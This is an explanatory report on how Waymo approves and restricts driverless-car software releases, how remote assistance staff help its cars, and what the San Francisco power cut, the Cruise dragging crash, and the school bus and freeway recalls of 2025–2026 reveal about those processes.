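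| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do | Searches for vulnerabilities, and active incidents |
| Verification | Whether the system meets each written requirement | Test results, and the risk from requirements not yet met |
| Bug review | The worst plausible result of each bug | Bugs from road driving and simulation |
| Risk management | Whether staff deal with known risks on time | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour |
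| Field monitoring | New dangers in the working fleet | Data and reports from cars in service |

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways Waymo predicts collisions. The first replays old driving logs with the new software, and the second simulates what would have happened each time a test driver took over if the driver had not done so. Replay covers far more miles, but the second method is more credible because the software controls the car for most of the drive. The reviewers also use data from earlier releases whose behaviour is still relevant.

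Some criteria make it harder for a company to qualify a release by doing well only on others. A car that stopped whenever it was unsure might cause few collisions itself, but it would do badly on the criterion for blocking traffic. Waymo pays particular attention to stops near fast roads and estimates how many collisions its cars contribute to by stopping or driving slowly.

Severe crashes are too rare for reviewers to judge a release by counting them, so reviewers also ask how often engineers still find new types of dangerous situation. Frequent discoveries suggest that the list of scenarios is far from complete.

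The process criteria are weaker evidence about the car itself, because engineers can finish every planned hazard analysis and still overlook a hazard. Under the risk management criterion, Waymo escalates any risk that remains above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it. A release can apparently meet this criterion with such risks still open, as long as reviewers have approved each one and staff are meeting their deadlines for resolving them.

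### How the board reaches a decision

Waymo does not add the twelve results into a single score. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one reliable total. Someone would also have to decide how many blocked junctions are as bad as one broken leg.

Each testing method has an owner, an expert who proposes its targets and reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides whether the release may be deployed. In 2020 its members were executives from Waymo's safety, engineering and product teams.

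The board approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder for managers to lower them to fit a disappointing result. New criteria usually start out as information for the reviewers, and Waymo makes them part of the formal review only after they have proved useful.

In 2023 Favarò and colleagues wrote that missing a target would delay a release's approval. The 2025 paper says that no criterion formally takes priority over the others and that a single failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable, though single events have blocked or restricted deployments. The board therefore has considerable discretion, and outsiders can't tell how large a shortfall it would accept.

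Waymo's safety case is mostly about this review process. Waymo argues that if staff apply the process consistently, the releases they approve will be acceptably safe. An error in the process could therefore affect many releases, so Waymo also checks its predictions against how the cars perform after launch.

### Limits the board can place on a release

The board can approve a release with restrictions, and it has four main ways to reduce the risk:

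- It can leave some conditions out of the operational design domain, such as dense fog.
- It can release the software in stages, to part of the fleet in each city at first.
- It can cap the total miles that the fleet may drive.
- It can give more of those miles to some cities than to others.

A mileage cap limits the harm from a mistaken prediction, although it doesn't make each mile safer. Suppose the reviewers think that a release will cause between one and four serious crashes per 100 million miles. If the board allows 10 million miles, it can expect 0.4 serious crashes at the higher rate.

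How miles are divided among cities matters because an approved condition can be more common in one city than another. Software approved for moderate rain will drive in it far more often in a city with 100 rainy days a year than in one with ten. The board can limit mileage in the wetter city until it has better evidence of how the software handles rain.

Staged release works well for catching common faults. Waymo's cars drove about 360,000 miles a day in California in the third quarter of 2026, so 5% of that fleet would drive about 18,000. If a new fault appeared once in 100,000 miles on average, engineers would have a 95% chance of seeing it within 17 days. With the whole fleet they would have the same chance in less than a day, but many more people would be exposed to the fault. If the fault appeared only once in a million miles, the smaller group would need about five and a half months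 to give engineers the same chance of seeing it. By then Waymo would probably have released the software more widely or replaced it.

A growing fleet exposes faults that a staged release missed. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new batch of oddities into real problems.

### Comparing a new version with the last one

A release can meet its targets and still be worse than the version it replaces. Waymo's reviewers therefore look for regressions in predicted collisions and link any changes to the engineering work behind them. They also receive what Waymo calls a "hillclimbing report", a set of measurements that engineers can repeat often to see whether each update improves performance. The report is for information and is not one of the twelve criteria.

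Averages can hide a regression. Suppose engineers run the old and new versions through the same large set of simulated situations and count the collisions:

| Situation | Old version | New version |
|--|--|--|
| Following vehicles and changing lanes | 52 | 35 |
| Other vehicles at junctions | 30 | 22 |
| Cyclists | 12 | 9 |
| Pedestrians stepping out between parked cars | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

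With the new version, collisions fall by 20%, but those with pedestrians more than double. If one in 100 collisions with a vehicle and one in five with a pedestrian or cyclist cause a serious injury, the expected number of serious injuries rises from about 4.4 to 5.2.

Engineers also need to know whether the increase could be due to chance. Because both versions faced the same situations, engineers can set aside those in which both crashed or neither did. Suppose both versions hit the pedestrian in five situations, only the old version did in one, and only the new version did in nine. If the update had made no difference, then in each of the ten situations where only one version crashed, it would have been equally likely to be either one. The chance that only the new version would crash in nine or more of those ten would be about 1%.

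That is strong evidence if the engineers chose in advance to examine these pedestrians. But if they made the same comparison for 50 kinds of situation, they would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one result this bad by luck. They would then need to run new situations of the same kind and see what the car did. They might also find a good explanation for the result, as when Waymo accepted more simulated pedestrian collisions from a release that it judged more cautious.

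Waymo's criteria should reveal the regression in this example, because Waymo separates collisions by severity and type and assesses those involving vulnerable road users separately. But the criteria would be less likely to reveal it if the engineers had counted all pedestrians together and the new version did much better at marked crossings. Dividing the results into finer groups helps, but it leaves fewer collisions in each group, which makes it harder to rule out chance differences.

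If the regression is real, the board can reject the release or ask for lower speeds beside parked cars. A mileage cap would reduce the number of people hurt, but the new version would still be more dangerous per mile than the one in service.

### The critics and Waymo's answer

Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, though they point to other Waymo papers for some examples. They argue that the industry and regulators need to agree on what to measure before they can agree on minimum values. This is a reasonable argument against setting industry-wide limits too soon, but it doesn't explain why Waymo can't publish its own targets. Without the numbers, a reader can't tell whether a target was demanding or whether Waymo lowered it from one release to the next.

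Philip Koopman, who helped write UL 4600, objects to the standard of safety itself. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines a fleet of cars that all drive like an average 18-year-old. The cars would be more dangerous than today's traffic, but regulators might find no specific defect to recall. This is a strong objection to relying on recalls, but a weaker one to Waymo's criteria, which also compare the car's predicted crash rate with that of human drivers.

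Koopman also thinks a better average safety record is not enough. In another of his examples, automation cuts US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He proposes separate limits, including no worse overall harm than human drivers cause, no substantial shift of risk onto any group of road users, and no unjustified breaches of traffic law. Under his proposal, a car that violates any one limit is unacceptable, however well it does on the rest.

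Waymo and Koopman therefore agree that one number is not enough, but Waymo's board can weigh a poor result against good ones. A practical argument for some discretion is that a safe release with a 5% chance of failing each of twelve independent tests by bad luck would fail at least one 46% of the time. But a company can repeat the failed test on new data instead of letting good results for passengers make up for bad ones for pedestrians.

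Koopman's other main objection is that companies judge themselves. *Independence and Safety* defines an independent reviewer as someone competent who has no substantial incentive to reach a particular conclusion. Even an honest employee would not qualify if their share options depended on a launch. Koopman also asks whether reviewers can veto a release. Waymo's Safety Board can veto one, but its members are Waymo executives, and Waymo wants to expand. Favarò and colleagues describe separate staff who test the safety case, but do not say whether these staff can veto a release.

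Waymo's best answer is an outside audit. Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, spent several months examining its safety case programme and remote assistance. The auditors read Waymo's policies and interviewed staff to check whether they followed those policies. They found that the safety case programme met an international standard and the guidance of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium.

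The audit is good evidence that Waymo has a serious process and uses it. It is much weaker evidence that any particular release was safe, because it covered how Waymo manages its safety case. The process has also missed failures that then appeared in ordinary traffic. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, and Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* argues that the failed attempts to fix this undermined Waymo's whole safety argument.

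Waymo could answer much of this criticism without publishing everything, by giving a regulator its targets before each evaluation and the results afterwards. Waymo's paper *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) argues that safety cases can show regulators the basis for each decision to deploy.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The United Nations adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, as UN News reports in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, which covers the official approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, and a global technical regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires a company to have a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case, and keep monitoring its vehicles after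 launch.

A UN official interviewed in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) said that Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States have endorsed the technical regulation. The regulation requires audits of a company's safety management, which matter because developers may change their software too often for an authority to repeat every test. But a well-run process can still approve a bad release, so authorities also need to see results from the cars.

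The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that each country has to implement the technical regulation through its own rule-making. Reports differ on when the UN rules take effect. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, while ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026. There are two sets of rules, which may explain the difference.

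The EU already had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426. They require a company to get approval from a national authority, which examines the company's safety management and evidence and can have the vehicle tested.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires official authorisation, and sets a safety standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver. The government planned to bring the full system into force in 2027 and to allow pilot services before then.

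China helped draft the UN technical regulation and is preparing a mandatory national standard. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will set more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4. 王's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) reports that the standard had been drafted by June and was awaiting approval, and that it includes standardised test scenarios. These could make results from different companies easier to compare, though developers might also tune their software to the published tests.

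The United States does not generally require federal approval of driving software before launch. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet existing safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. Koopman told Congress in 2023 that the rules placed no meaningful limits on companies developing the technology (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*).

Some states require more, including California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles approves where and under what conditions a company may deploy driverless cars. On 21 November 2025 it let Waymo expand into more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, and use a new vehicle called the Ojai. Waymo then asked the state's utilities regulator to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's own board decides when a new software version is ready for the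 cars, within the limits of these permits.

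## Remote staff who help driverless cars

A driverless car has no test driver to handle problems, so companies employ remote staff to help. Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo's reviewers assess this help, along with the software and the vehicle, as part of each release. Remote staff can get a stuck car moving again, but they can also hold up traffic by answering late or cause a dangerous manoeuvre by answering wrongly.

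### Remote assistance, remote driving, monitoring and recovery

Remote staff are often called remote drivers, but most of them can't drive the car:

| Kind of help | What the person does | Who drives |
|--|--|--|
| Remote assistance | Answers a question or suggests a path | The automated driving system |
| Remote driving | Steers and controls speed over a network | The remote person |
| Monitoring | Watches one or more cars for problems | The automated driving system |
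| Roadside recovery | Goes to the car and drives or tows it away | The person at the scene |

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American developers about their remote staff, and all seven replied by letter. Aurora (2026) says its staff can give its driverless lorries only information or advice. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox also say their staff do not drive vehicles remotely.

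Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February, Waymo had used it only in training.

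Waymo's and Tesla's staff connect to a car only when it or a passenger needs help, and do not watch the cars continuously. Zoox monitors its fleet, but its staff give guidance only when a car requests it. Remote assistance therefore depends on the car recognising that it has a problem, and software that has failed to detect a cyclist won't send staff a question about that cyclist.

### One request from start to finish

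Suppose a Motional taxi reaches a hotel entrance where cones block the inner lane. The car stops and sends the remote centre in Las Vegas a request for help and a proposed plan, such as waiting for the lane to clear. An agent sees the scene through the car's outside cameras and sensors, but cannot see the cabin. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes to reach a free outer lane. The driving system then checks that path against what its sensors detect at that moment, and follows it only if it is safe.

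Waymo's requests range from checking whether the car is clean or occupied to finding a way round an obstacle. Its system sends each request to an agent certified for that type of task, and a more experienced team in the United States deals with collisions and the police. The average answer takes "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter. The car keeps working on the problem and usually solves it before the agent replies. It can also reject a suggestion or delay acting on it. In a video Waymo published, a car waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

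If an Aurora lorry gets no answer from remote staff, it should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. A Motional car stays stopped, and the company may send someone to it. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the remote centre. But even a car with a working connection can wait a long time for an answer, so it matters where the car waits.

### What the companies disclosed in 2026

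Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares the seven companies, using their letters and later correspondence:

| Company | Where remote staff work | Delay in sending information one way |
|--|--|--|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back |
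| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, although Waymo keeps its detailed staffing ratios confidential. By October the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars, so Waymo would need 93 to 105 agents on duty to keep the same ratio.

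About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They hold Philippine driving licences and receive training in American road rules. Markey's office calls using these agents an unnecessary safety risk because they have not passed an American driving test. Waymo's training may cover the same rules as the test, but outsiders would need to compare the error rates of agents who have and have not passed it to know whether passing matters.

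All seven companies refused to tell the Senate how often their cars receive help. California requires Waymo to report some of this, and its assistants helped its cars there 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026. The cars probably made more requests than that, since they resolve most of them before an assistant answers. Motional disclosed only the mix of its requests. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of them in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026, after the company improved its software's ability to change lanes and avoid obstacles. This shows progress on one type of problem, but not how often the cars need help.

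Delay matters most when someone is driving remotely. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels about 4 metres in that time at 30 miles an hour, but only 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 miles an hour.

According to the senator's office, no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. The office criticises Waymo for the longer delay on connections to the Philippines. Waymo replies that the network route matters more than physical distance, and that its two US centres have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. An extra 100 milliseconds matters little if the car is standing still and the agent needs several seconds to understand the scene. The total time from request to answer matters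 more, because a pedestrian may step out or a bus may start loading children during that time. None of the letters includes the longest time a car has waited for an answer.

### How a backlog forms

A remote centre can cope easily on an ordinary day and still fall far behind when many cars need help at once. Suppose a company has 3,000 cars and 70 agents, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. Together the agents can answer 140 requests a minute.

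| How often each car sends a request | Requests per minute | What happens |
|--|--|--|
| Once an hour | 50 | About 25 agents are busy at a time |
| Every 21 minutes | About 140 | All 70 agents are busy all the time |
| Every 10 minutes | 300 | The backlog grows by 160 in the first minute |

In the last case, the backlog eventually levels off because waiting cars do not send new requests. If each car needs help again ten minutes after getting an answer, about 1,600 cars, more than half the fleet, end up stationary at any time, and each waits about 11 minutes.

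The company could handle 300 requests a minute with 150 agents, or with its 70 agents if they answered each request in 14 seconds. The extra agents would be idle most of the year, though, and rushing would probably lead to more mistakes. The company could also change the software so that the cars request help less often, but the cars would then make more decisions without a human check.

### The San Francisco power cut

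On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

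Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed account. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and answers began to take longer. Waymo suspended its taxi service at 5.55 p.m. and worked to park its cars or return them to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion or other drivers rather than slow answers from remote staff.

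Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or how long agents took to answer them, but the queue example shows how one city could overwhelm a worldwide team. If 829 cars each sent a request every five minutes, agents would receive about 166 a minute, more than the 70 agents in the example could handle, even without requests from anywhere else.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews. The city acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

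The people who answer Waymo's emergency line fell behind as well. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Six months earlier, dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on five calls during another emergency without getting an effective response.

Answering requests one at a time may not have been enough to clear the streets. Stanford CIS, a centre that studies law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. If three cars are stuck in a row, answering the last one doesn't help until the first has moved, so the order in which agents answer requests can matter as much as how quickly they answer.

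Waymo later told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars, and that emergency workers had moved two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The city found at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved driverless cars.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that the cars there have more information and send fewer requests. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, as saying that cars in a marked area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. Marking an area deals directly with the cause of the backlog, but it also removes a human check, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars can tell a dark signal from a working one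 that is hard to see.

Waymo says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative couldn't tell city supervisors how many people it had added. A California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

A fix for dark traffic lights doesn't prepare the fleet for every kind of disruption. KQED (2026) reports that Waymo's cars caused a "traffic meltdown" during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor has asked the state to require proof that driverless cars are ready for large crowds and unusual traffic.

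### The Cruise crash of October 2023

In San Francisco the cars waited too long for people to answer. In an earlier crash in the same city, a car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, moved before anyone could understand what had happened. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events of 2 October 2023 from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned:

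| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|--|--|
| −2.9 | A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.8 | She entered the Cruise car's lane, when immediate braking would still have avoided her |
| 0 | The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, and its software wrongly recorded a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stopped on top of her |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, dragging her along |
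| Within 5 | Remote staff connected to its video and sound |
| 5.8 | The software detected that a wheel was slipping and began to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stopped after dragging her about 20 feet |

The car stopped for only a twentieth of a second, so no remote agent could have assessed the scene before it moved again. Cruise had designed the car to pull over after a crash to reduce the risk of another one. Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision in fast traffic, but is extremely dangerous when a person is under the car. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

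Exponent, an engineering firm hired to find the technical causes, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from the remote centre before moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap (2024)* makes the same suggestion, and adds that Cruise could have kept a safety driver in the car while still developing the technology.

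If every car waits at a dark junction, the cars can block a city. But a collision with a pedestrian usually involves only one car, and making sure that nobody is underneath it is worth a few minutes of blocked traffic.

Waymo says in its letter that its cars pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from remote staff. But a Waymo car that hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, first stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

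Cruise also handled information from its remote staff badly. These contractors in Arizona reported that they could "see and hear the bumps" and that the car was already pulling over when they connected. Koopman concludes that they seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out the next morning. But Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw.

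A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, examines what the company told officials. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators and city officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to rely on a full video to show what had happened, but connection problems probably disrupted the video in three meetings, and the staff there did not mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators or assess the safety of the cars, so its report is much better evidence about Cruise's disclosures than about its engineering.

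### When the remote answer is wrong

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

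All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. A car can do this fairly easily if an agent suggests a path through a parked van, because its sensors detect the van. It is much harder when the agent is asked to interpret what the sensors detect. Waymo's software could not interpret the bus signals with confidence, so it had no reliable way to check the agent's answer.

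Markey's office asks whether this agent lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff can't explain the mistake. The preliminary report doesn't say what the agent saw or why they answered wrongly.

Remote agents' answers can reduce a car's total mistakes while adding new ones. Suppose a car is unsure in 1,000 situations and its best guess would be right in 900 of them. Agents answer correctly 98% of the time, regardless of whether the car's guess was right, and the car always follows their answers. Mistakes fall from 100 to 20, but in 18 of those 20 cases the car would have been right without help. A company that counts only the mistakes its agents correct will miss these 18.

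Motional told Markey that remote assistance had never caused or contributed to a crash or near miss. Waymo and May Mobility called the details of such events confidential, and Tesla's letter did not address the question. The Austin case is clear evidence that a wrong answer from remote staff can lead to dangerous driving, but it is very little evidence of how often this happens.

### Testing the people and the car together

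Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the important question is whether the car and remote assistant together are safe enough. Companies mostly describe testing each separately.

Motional trains its agents for about 60 days, in the classroom, on a closed course and under supervision. May Mobility's agents practise in simulation, then help real vehicles away from public roads before helping them on public roads. Waymo trains agents on recordings of real events and tests them on each type of request. It checks samples of their work for correctness and speed, and recertifies them every six months. If an agent makes a mistake, Waymo immediately suspends their certification until they have had more training. Waymo also checks in each software release that the car refuses unsafe paths.

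These are sensible precautions, but Waymo has not published how often its agents are wrong. It could measure this by adding recorded scenes with known answers to the agents' normal work. Agents would have to answer about 3,000 of these questions without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is wrong. Even at one error in 1,000, they would have given about 160 wrong answers in California alone in the third quarter of 2026.

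Agents should also receive the test questions at busy and quiet times, and at different points in their shifts. Unlike test drivers, remote agents join a scene without having seen what led up to it and have only seconds to understand it. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Measuring errors and response times throughout a shift would show whether longer hours make agents less reliable.

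TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo included several days at a remote centre, and Waymo announced the favourable result a month before the San Francisco power cut. An audit can confirm that agents receive proper training and follow procedures without showing whether there are enough of them for an emergency.

Waymo could find that out by sending its remote centre a simulated surge of requests based on the December power cut. San Francisco wants regulators to require each company to have an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet and to test it in exercises with local agencies. Such tests will become more important if Waymo reaches its target of 20,000 cars. If each car sent one request an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, Waymo would need at least 167 agents on duty on an ordinary day.

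## Checking whether fixes work on the road

After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo changed how its cars deal with dark traffic lights. Engineers can test such a change in simulation and on a track, but they learn whether it works on the road only when the fleet meets similar situations again. In 2025 and 2026 Waymo released fixes to keep its cars from driving past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, but the cars continued to do both.

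### From a field problem to a recall

A company may learn of a fault from its own monitoring, a police citation, a complaint or the news. Staff must then work out how often the fault occurs and how much harm it could do. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee reviews the events and can order restrictions or an urgent software change. The Safety Board, which also approves new releases, decides whether to issue a recall.

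While engineers look for the cause of a problem, a company can limit the danger by keeping its cars away from the conditions in which it occurs. In May 2026 Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had no software fix yet, so it had tightened the weather limits and updated the maps for every affected car by 20 April. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

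After engineers change the software, they run the usual replay, simulation and regression tests. If the problem is urgent, the company can then release the change as a hotfix instead of waiting for the next scheduled update.

In a software recall, a company formally notifies NHTSA that its software has a safety defect and fixes the defect with an update. The company writes the notice itself, giving the number of vehicles, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. No car has to go to a garage, and Waymo has no outside owners to notify because it owns the whole fleet.

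Companies often file a recall notice after they have released the fix. In May 2025, for example, Waymo recalled software older than its 7 November 2024 release in 1,212 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). A recall notice can therefore show that a company has replaced its software without showing that the replacement works.

If problems continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the remedy works and, in some cases, whether the recall covered enough vehicles. NHTSA also opens these queries for ordinary cars. In October 2026 it opened one into Ford Maverick pickups after five owners complained that the rear-view camera froze despite a software update meant to prevent it.

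### The school bus case

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that was letting children off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, which means other traffic must wait. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side. A news report led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an inquiry on 17 October, described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened already.

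Waymo explained the cause in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already included features that stop the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that change, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and moved it on while the stop arm was still out. This was a regression in which new predictions caused a failure through the older blocking features, which engineers had not changed.

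Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then kept going. In October engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The Field Safety Committee ordered a hotfix on 30 October. Waymo validated it, then installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

On 2 December the Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including figures on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. The next day the regulator, NHTSA, sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), asking for more information so that it could look for similar incidents. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles and listed no collisions and 12 citations, all from between 25 September and 14 November. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by the time of the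 recall, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Atlanta's schools recorded six other violations.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the company's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. He added that high standards meant recognising "when our behavior should be better", according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*.

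Incidents continued after the hotfix. The Austin incident in which a car passed a bus after a remote agent's wrong answer happened on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo had finished installing the hotfix. Another incident in Austin two days later involved a bus on a special-needs route, according to the NTSB.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query because most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025. It wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It called the number of incidents large but gave no figure.

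### The freeway construction case

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026, according to its recall notices:

| Date | Cars that entered | What followed |
|--|--|--|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 in Phoenix | Temporary limits on freeway driving |
| 18 May | 7 in the San Francisco Bay Area | A freeway pause, a recall and new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | A software update on 6 November |
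| 9 November | 3 | A state ban, a national pause and another recall |

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into construction zones that had been scheduled in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn about closures and respond to them. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

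Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, a day after the Bay Area events. The company said it had done so voluntarily and had notified state and federal regulators, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and a week later decided on a recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles.

The new software, which Waymo began installing on 16 June, recognised construction zones better and gave them more priority. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also improved how it handled planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. Waymo's recall notice dates the first return to freeways to 25 June, while Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported it at the end of July.

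Waymo's cars began driving into closed lanes again in the autumn. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the later recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 9 November as the date when the next three cars drove into coned-off lanes.

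California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited two recent incidents. In one, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The ban covers driverless testing as well as the taxi service (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026).

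Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on US 101 and that its cars hit nothing there. It then paused freeway driving in the rest of the country while it evaluated the cars' performance. It had been using freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

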